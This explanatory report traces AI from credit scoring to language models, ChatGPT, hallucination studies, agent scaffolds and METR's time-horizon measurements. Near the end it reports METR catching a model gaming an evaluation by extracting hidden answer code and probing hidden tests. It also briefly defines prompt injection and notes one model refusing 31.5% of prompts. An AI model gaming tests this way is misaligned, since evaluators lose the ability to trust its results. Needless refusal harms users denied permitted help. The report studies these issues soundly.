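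The usual reply is that the human judgement these systems replace also errs, and often does worse. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s US credit managers relied on "intuition", and women typically needed a male co-signer even if they had jobs. Statistical scoring was partly an attempt to avoid this. The department's more recent examinations of other lenders found cases where staff had too much discretion over loan applications, so the problem persists.

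*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. It estimated that using the algorithm to choose whom to detain could cut failures to appear in court by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people with no more failures to appear. These estimates came from a simulation, and the court records had the same gap as a lender's, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to address this gap. The estimates still assume that failure to appear is the outcome that matters, which is one of the assumptions Wang and colleagues dispute.

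Each side's argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Repayment is recorded fairly clearly and is close to what a lender cares about, so a credit score probably improves on a loan officer's hunch for people with extensive credit records, and less surely for people with sparse ones. The case for the Dutch model was much weaker, because an "incorrect" benefit claim could be a fraud or a missing receipt, and the penalty was ruinous in either case. A more accurate model would have mattered less than a smaller penalty and an official who was able and willing to overrule the score.

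## Why did general-purpose language models spread beyond one-task prediction?

A lender that had a credit model still needed a separate model to detect fraud. For each new task, someone had to collect past cases, record how each one turned out, and train and maintain a model. General-purpose language models removed most of that work for the organisations that used them. They could also do jobs for which nobody had recorded past outcomes, such as drafting a letter.

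### Learning to predict the next token

A language model first learns to continue text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that in training the text "The borrower repaid the" is followed by "loan". If the model gave "loan" a probability of 0.05, its error on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error over billions of predictions. To write something new, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

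Predicting the next word is technically still a classification task, with tens of thousands of possible classes, but nobody has to collect the labels separately. Fair, Isaac's analysts had to find out whether each borrower had repaid, whereas the next word is already in the text. Developers can therefore train on almost any text they can collect, a stage they call pretraining.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI drew more heavily on sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web archive. Text this varied includes questions with their answers, sentences with their translations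 and articles with their summaries. A model that gets better at continuing such text also gets better at answering questions, translating and summarizing, even though nobody has trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

### Describing a task in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers were already pretraining language models and then fine-tuning them, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, so each new task still needed a new dataset. They tested whether GPT-3 could instead perform a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. It could take in 2,048 tokens at once, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

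A bank could use this method to sort customers' messages. An employee writes out a few old messages, each followed by the right department, then adds a new message and leaves its department blank. The model continues the pattern by filling in the department.

Without any training on the task, GPT-3 scored close to specialist models on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. It got 14.4% right with only an instruction, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with several. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for question answering scored 37.4%, and a version with extra pretraining for the purpose scored 44.7%.

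The examples were about other questions, so they can't have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers may have been unfamiliar to the model. If so, the examples mainly showed it what kind of answer to give. On TriviaQA, another question-answering test, GPT-3 already got 64.3% right without examples, and several examples raised that only to 71.2%. Results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, also fit this explanation. Without examples, a model can't tell that the passage should end after exactly one word. Several examples raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, but a single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one example isn't enough to reveal the pattern.

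Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but found that this made little difference on most tests. Fine-tuned models still performed much better on some tasks. The result mattered mainly because people could get a usable answer on a new task with little effort.

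### Tuning on instructions and preferences

A model trained only to continue text doesn't reliably do what people ask. If someone types "Write a letter disputing a card charge", the most likely continuation may be another writing exercise, because web pages often list several together. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fixed much of this by tuning GPT-3 in three steps to produce InstructGPT.

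1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. GPT-3 produced answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 to raise the scores.

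The reward model is predictive AI, and its arithmetic resembles a credit scorecard's. The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a contractor will prefer the first. If one answer scores 1.1 points higher than another, the odds are about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. The reward model has the same weakness as YouTube's watch time, because a predicted preference is only a stand-in for a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that kept the tuned model close to the version from the first step.

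Tuning made a small model more useful to these raters than a huge one. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. But the raters weren't the customers who had written the prompts, and the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

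The answers people preferred also weren't always more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, most of the tuned models did better than GPT-3. The exception was the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than an untuned model of its size.

Ouyang and colleagues also recorded what customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of a sample of their prompts, while classification, the standard task of predictive AI, made up only 3.5%. The sample came from a web page where customers tried out the models and excluded prompts from their finished products, so it may understate routine classification. Even so, it suggests that demand came largely from work that scoring models had not done.

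### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Its announcement described nearly the same training method as for InstructGPT, with conversations added to the data (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model had finished pretraining early that year. Much of what was new was therefore how people could access the model, since anyone could now use one for free by typing into a chat window, without programming.

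The tuning had improved too. OpenAI gave InstructGPT and ChatGPT a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how much he had enjoyed his visit, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. But MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) warned on the day of the launch that ChatGPT still made things up.

ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted OpenAI's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). All these counts come from OpenAI, and they measure how many people use the product, not how much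 they rely on it or how often it is right.

### The economics of one model for many tasks

Prompted models change which tasks are worth automating. Suppose a bank could either pay 60,000 dollars for a custom model that sorts messages and costs almost nothing to run, or spend 1,000 dollars writing and testing a prompt and then pay a supplier 0.2 cents per message. The custom model becomes cheaper only after about 30 million messages. A department that gets 50,000 messages a year would need nearly 600 years to reach that number, while a card network might handle that many payments in a day. The prompted model is therefore the obvious choice for thousands of small tasks that never justified a modelling team, and a manager with no technical staff can set one up.

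Labelling and specialist staff are still needed, but the supplier now pays for them and spreads the cost over all its customers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that models this expensive pay off only if people use them repeatedly. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to sell one model for as many purposes as possible. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, expects a few very large models to replace many task-specific ones and to give the corporations that control them more power over AI. This shift also makes many firms dependent on the same model.

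Use of OpenAI's models by other firms' software has grown even faster than ChatGPT's audience. According to Willison's notes, OpenAI's programming interface handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, a 30-fold rise, while weekly ChatGPT users rose eightfold. OpenAI later reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Some of the increase probably comes from longer prompts and from agents, which use many more tokens per task, so the number of customers has probably grown more slowly than the traffic.

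Easy deployment also makes it easy to skip testing. To train a predictive model, a bank must collect cases with known outcomes, and it can set some aside to test the model. A bank that only writes a prompt for a language model may never collect such cases. If the task is sorting messages, the bank can still label a few hundred and count the model's mistakes. Letters to customers are harder to test because there are many acceptable ways to write one, and no later event shows whether a letter was good in the way that repayment helps show whether a credit score was accurate. A letter can be polite and accurate and still leave out what the customer most needed to know.

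The bank also doesn't own the model. It usually can't inspect the training data, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version that responds differently to the same prompt. Small changes in wording can matter too. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the model could respond that it didn't know an answer, then give the correct one when the user reworded the question. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues that developers of widely used models have a greater duty of care than ordinary model developers, since their design choices affect so many people. That is reasonable, but a supplier can't test every use its customers think of, so much of the testing falls to those customers. Many of them chose a prompted model because they had no one to do such work.

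### Why these systems count as reactive

Chat assistants count as reactive because a person prompts each answer and normally decides what to do with it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. They concluded that much of ChatGPT's economic value came from helping people make decisions.

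The person in between can catch a mistake only if they check the text and have something to check it against. Two court cases show how this check can fail.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and the brief filed in March 2023 cited several court decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them. When the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, they submitted fake opinions that ChatGPT had generated. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received a reply confirming that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain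 responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Legal citations are easy to invent because they follow a fixed pattern of two party names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many of them can produce a convincing new one without any record of such a case. Asking the same model whether the case exists is a poor check because the answer comes from the same source. A search in a legal database would have exposed the invention within minutes, but the lawyers didn't do one until the other side complained.

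*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer who relied on a chatbot's false answer. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its site explained, and it refused to refund him. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website over another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

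The Moffatt case is weak evidence of hallucination, though commentators often cite it as an example. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, and the tribunal's decision doesn't identify the technology behind the chatbot. The case is more useful for what it settled about responsibility. Unlike the lawyers in New York, who had a professional duty to check and the means to do so, Moffatt was a customer asking the airline about its own policy, so it made little sense to expect him to catch the error. A bank that lets a chatbot answer customers without review is in Air Canada's position, even if the chatbot can't move any money.

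### Measuring hallucination

Hallucination is hard to train away, partly because of how people judge answers. OpenAI's 2022 announcement gave three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against, so the reward reflected the trainers' preferences. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And a trainer's example answer reflects what the trainer knows, which may teach the model to state things it has no basis for.

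Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, and had people mark anything that was added. 41% of GPT-3's answers contained such additions, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured something narrower, how often models invent the names of software packages. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, and models that write code often recommend one. If the package doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name and upload harmful code for the next person who follows the advice. In about 40,000 answers from each of five models, the share of mentioned packages that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, the best model of 2024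 had a rate of 3.59%, so the best of these five was no better.

The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of responses containing one, 2.15%. The second share is low mainly because the model refused 31.5% of the prompts, and a refusal contains no packages. Without the refusals, it rises to about 3.1%. A model can therefore look more reliable by answering less often, so a buyer would want both figures. The study covers only five models, including two small, cheap ones, and a single kind of claim, so it doesn't give a general error rate for language models.

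Results look much better when a model works from data it can consult. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases, including company reports and hospital records, and write down what they found. It counted a finding as hallucinated if the model couldn't have derived it from the data, even if the finding was true. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average rate of 4.08%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.85% and Gemini 3 Flash 0.61%, and most of the other models had none. The rate also varied by task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 1.11% on one of the three databases and 6.15% on the hospital records.

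These percentages cannot be compared directly, because one is a share of answers, one a share of package names and one a share of findings. They are also averages over test prompts, so a bank whose customers ask mostly about unusual fees could have a much higher error rate than any of them.

### Checking a score and checking a sentence

It is hard to tell from one borrower whether a credit score is wrong. If a borrower with a predicted 2% risk of default does default, the prediction may still have been right, since 2 in every 100 such borrowers should. Errors are fairly easy to detect across many borrowers, using the defaults a lender already records in its accounts. If 10,000 borrowers each have a predicted risk of 2%, about 200 should default. If 400 do, chance is not a plausible explanation, and either the model is wrong or conditions have changed.

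A single false statement from a language model may be easy to expose, since one search can show that a court case doesn't exist. Measuring the model's overall error rate is often harder than it is for a predictive model, because a thousand answers to different questions don't produce a default rate. Someone has to check each claim, and for some, such as advice on whether to accept a settlement, there may be nothing to check against. Complaints help only a little, because customers who don't know an answer is wrong won't complain about it.

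Checking a random sample is the usual substitute. If a bank checks 300 answers and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month, that still allows up to 1,000 wrong ones. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, employees would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding a mistake, and repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model.

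## How does a language model become an agent?

A language model on its own only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, also called a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

### The loop

At the centre of the scaffold is a short program, which looks something like this:

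```
state = goal + rules + descriptions of the tools

repeat at most 20 times:
    step = language_model(state)       # choose the next step
    if step is a final answer:
        stop and return it
    if step is not permitted:
        result = "refused"
    else:
        result = run_tool(step)        # carry out the tool call
    state = state + step + result      # update the state

stop and pass the case to a person
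```

Only the line that calls the language model needs AI. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it the goal, the rules and the record of earlier steps every time. The limit of 20 is a stopping condition. Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, describes stopping conditions as a common way to keep control. Without one, an agent that kept repeating a failed search could continue running and adding charges until somebody noticed.

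Long runs cost more than one might expect because the model rereads the whole record at each step. Suppose the goal, rules and tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over 8 calls the model reads 52,000 tokens, and over 80 calls it reads 3.4 million, so ten times as many steps means about 65 times as much reading. (Suppliers reduce the cost by saving some of the computation on text the model has already processed.)

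Arunkumar and colleagues write the loop as four equations:

Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)
Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)
Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)
Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

S is the true state of the world at step t, and O is the part the agent can observe. M is the agent's memory, which the scaffold updates with the new observation, the previous plan Z and the feedback E from the last action. The model then produces a new plan Z and an action A. In a card dispute, S includes whether the customer made the purchase, which the agent can't observe directly and has to infer from records. The sign "~" means the model draws its plan and action from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same dispute can take different steps.

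### Tool calls

The scaffold gives the model each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model requests a tool by writing text in a fixed format, such as `issue_refund(transaction="T4471")`. The scaffold reads the request, checks the permissions, runs the matching code in the bank's systems and adds the reply to the state.

The bank can therefore enforce limits in the scaffold. An instruction in the prompt to refund no more than 500 dollars makes a larger refund less likely, but a check in the scaffold can block it whatever the model writes. The bank also needs to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which text returned by a tool contains hidden instructions that the model then follows.

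Poorly designed tools cause mistakes that look like failures of the model. Anthropic built a coding agent that kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it had moved to a different folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the errors stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. A bank could similarly design a refund tool that takes only a transaction number and looks up the amount, so the model can't enter the wrong amount.

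### Planning

An agent can choose each step as it comes, or its model can write a plan first. The plan becomes part of the state, and the model can follow or revise it as results arrive. For the disputed payment, the model might plan to confirm the charge, look for signs of fraud, read the refund policy and then decide.

Some agents plan more elaborately. Arunkumar and colleagues describe tree search, in which the model drafts several possible sequences of steps and compares them before acting, and reflection, in which it criticises its own plan or failed attempt and tries again. Tree search soon requires a lot of computation, since three options at each of four steps make 81 sequences. It also works best where the agent can try a move and undo it. A bank's agent can't issue a refund as a test, so it has to compare options using the model's predictions of the results. Newer reasoning models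 do much of their planning within a single call, and developers can set how much computation a model uses for it.

### Memory

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than GPT-3 did. A long task can still exceed the context window, so the scaffold has to delete old material, summarise it, or store it and retrieve it when needed. A summary can omit details that matter later. For example, if a summary of a long dispute leaves out that the customer still has her card, the agent may treat the card as stolen.

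An agent can save notes on how it handled a case and read them again months later. This helps with repeated work but also preserves mistakes. A note that wrongly describes a customer as a frequent complainer could count against her in every later dispute.

Many agents use retrieval to find the right material in a large store. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, much as a recommender does for films and customers. It then does the same for the question and adds the closest passages to the context window. A close match can still be the wrong document. Last year's refund policy may resemble the question as closely as this year's, so the bank has to remove old versions or label them clearly.

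### Coordination

One agent can delegate part of a job to another. The first agent's scaffold can handle this as an ordinary tool call: it sends an instruction, and a second loop runs with its own state and tools and returns an answer. Anthropic uses the term "orchestrator-workers" for one such arrangement, in which a central model divides up the task, delegates the pieces and combines the results. It suits jobs whose pieces can't be listed in advance, such as changing a program when it isn't clear how many files will be affected.

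Each worker has its own context window, and several can run at once. The bank can also give them different permissions, so that the worker reading a shop's documents has no access to the refund tool. But the central agent usually sees only what a worker reports, so it may not notice that the worker misread a document.

Adding agents also adds messages to supervise. Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, from stars, where one agent coordinates the others, and meshes, where agents communicate directly. Ten agents need nine links in a star but 45 in a mesh where every agent can message every other.

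One agent can also check another's work, though two agents that run on the same model may share the same errors.

### Fixed workflows and agents

Many products sold as agents are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows, in which developers set the order of steps in code instead of leaving it to the model. In a workflow for card disputes, a model might sort the customer's message, code looks up the payment, the model drafts a summary, and an employee receives it, always in that order. An agent with the same tools could skip a step, repeat one, or look up something the developers hadn't thought of.

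A workflow is easier to test than an agent because it has few possible paths. An agent that can use six tools over eight steps has about 1.7 million sequences of tool calls available. In practice, the agent would use only a small fraction of them, but nobody can predict which ones. Anthropic therefore advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, often a single call to a model, and to use agents when they can't predict the steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound from one step to the next.

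The boundary between workflows and agents isn't sharp. Anthropic counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow, even though the central model chooses the subtasks. Arunkumar and colleagues report a shift towards systems that combine both, in which developers define the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model makes the decisions within each stage. For example, a bank could let an agent investigate a dispute in any order but lock the refund tool until the agent has checked the fraud score and the policy. This would prevent the worst shortcuts with little loss of flexibility.

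### One disputed payment, step by step

In the made-up run below, the agent handles the 180-dollar dispute from the start of this report. It may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars without approval.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the payment | 180 dollars to an online shop, two days ago | |
| 2 | Read the customer's history | Six years with the bank, no earlier disputes | |
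| 3 | **Request a score from the fraud model** | 0.83, above the cut-off of 0.80 | An investigator could take over cases with scores near the cut-off |
| 4 | Search the refund policy | A refund is allowed if the score is above the cut-off and the customer didn't receive the goods | |
| 5 | Request the shop's delivery record | The parcel went to a city where she has never lived | |
| 6 | **Write the finding to the dispute record** | The bank's record now lists the payment as probable fraud | An employee could review the finding before it becomes final |
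| 7 | **Issue the refund** | 180 dollars reach her account | An employee could approve or reject the payment first |
| 8 | Send her a message | She learns the outcome | An employee could read the message before it goes out |

After the eighth result, the model returns a final answer and the loop stops.

The first five steps only read data. In the fourth, the agent found that the policy depends on whether the customer received the goods, so it requested the delivery record in the fifth. If the parcel had gone to her home, the agent might have passed the case to an investigator. A fixed workflow could include the same check, but only if its developers had thought of it.

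Step 3 calls the same kind of predictive model that banks have used since the 1990s. The language model reads the score as one more piece of text and may give it too much or too little weight, unless the scaffold enforces the cut-off. The tool's description has to explain what the score means, or the language model may mistake it for a probability.

The best place to require approval is just before step 7, when the evidence is complete and no money has moved. If approval were required only above 500 dollars, nobody would see this case until after the money had moved.

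### From ReAct to coding agents

The loop in its current form comes largely from *ReAct*, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues published in October 2022. Researchers had already prompted language models to reason in writing and, separately, to issue actions. *ReAct* combined the two by having the model write a short thought, take an action and read the result before writing the next thought.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real products. On ALFWorld, ReAct's best prompt completed 71% of the tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without written thoughts and 37% for an earlier system trained on a large set of demonstrations. ReAct's average across six prompts, 57%, also beat both. On WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than acting without thoughts or the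 systems trained on human shopping sessions. Human experts succeeded about 60% of the time. ReAct's prompts contained only one or two worked examples, so a developer could build an agent for a new task without training a model.

Toolformer, from Schick and colleagues at Meta in February 2023, trained the model itself to use tools. The model inserted possible tool calls, for instance to a calculator, into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results helped it predict the words that followed, and trained it on the text with those calls included. It learned when a tool was useful without people labelling each case.

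The following month, a wide audience saw GPT-4 run in a loop towards an open-ended goal in AutoGPT, an open-source program by Toran Bruce Richards. It could search the web, save files and create its own subtasks, but it often got stuck repeating them. The loop was easy to build, but the models of 2023 weren't good enough at detecting and correcting their own mistakes to run in it for long.

In June 2023, OpenAI made tool calls more reliable by introducing function calling. Developers could describe their functions to models that OpenAI had tuned to request function calls in a structured format. Before that, a scaffold often had to extract the request from free text, and a stray word could make the extraction fail.

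Most software still had no tool that a model could call. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. It completed only 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, but that was nearly double the next-best system's score. An agent that works this way can in principle operate any program a person can, but it can also click the wrong thing. Arunkumar and colleagues note that an earlier system for filling in web forms invented the coordinates of small buttons.

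A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. If 10 AI applications each need a separate connector for each of 50 tools, developers have to write 500 connectors. With a shared standard they need about 60, one for each application and one for each tool. The protocol also gives an organisation one place to list the approved tools and log their use.

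Reinforcement learning on long tasks then improved the model inside the loop. InstructGPT had learned from people's rankings of single answers. To train an agent, developers can let a model attempt a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and reward the run if the repaired program passes its tests. The reward then reflects everything the model did, including how it recovered from errors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained its deep research tool, which browses the web, and its coding agent Codex this way.

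Programming suited this method because software can check much of the work. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed in May. Such agents read files, edit them, run the tests and use any failures to choose the next change. Anthropic had already given tests as a main reason agents work well for coding, but cautioned that people still had to check whether a change suited the wider system. The coding agents of 2026 run the same loop with stronger models and on much longer tasks.

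### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

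METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

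P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of model as a modern credit scorecard, with the length of the task in place of facts about a borrower.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The first four values below come from that release, and the last two come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary.

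| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, which is about eight doublings in three years. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace might have increased since 2024, which the later values support.

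The individual numbers are less certain than the trend. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the change of tasks alone raised it by more than half. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January values in the table predate this correction.

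Equal ratios on this scale may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, the growth in the table overstates early progress and understates later progress.

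#### Half the time and four times in five

A bank wouldn't let an agent issue refunds if it got half of them wrong. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. According to METR figures relayed in a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon on the older tasks was 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

Those two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 95% of 4-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extending it to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. That figure is rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the estimate still shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

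At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success also varies from task to task. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a bank could tell which tasks the agent would reliably complete, it could safely delegate much longer tasks than the 80% horizon suggests. To find out, it would have to test the agent repeatedly on the bank's own work.

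#### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An agent's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could already do most of the tasks.

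Suppose only ten informative tasks are left, and each takes people 20 hours. An agent that completes five has a 50% horizon of 20 hours. If it completes seven, its horizon is about 57 hours, assuming a curve with GPT-5's slope. Two lucky runs or two faulty tasks would therefore nearly triple the result.

Cheating makes the horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same ReAct scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs, so METR couldn't give a reliable figure.

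METR has since turned to harder, messier tasks. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November it published a broader update, whose full title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

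#### Results on everyday work

METR's tasks are neater than most jobs because they come with full instructions and software can usually score the result. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

OpenAI's internal figures are closer to everyday work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. These agents succeed about half the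 time on tasks of only a few hours, although METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring.

Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the forecasts are too high, but how fast agents are improving is less clear. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's do, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length corresponds to a horizon about 3.6 times as long. Over seven or eight months, that is a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's recent trend. Naam's claim about growth is based on the horizon at 80% reliability, which he finds rose much more slowly for OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied. Agents may therefore be improving quickly at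 completing long tasks some of the time, but more slowly at completing them reliably. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could distort either comparison.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

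## Was the move from tools to agents foreseen, and could it have been avoided?

Writers on AI risk were debating whether advanced AI would advise people or act for them a decade before language models could do either well. Several foresaw the move to agents, though some of their reasons turned out to be wrong.

### Tool AI and its critics

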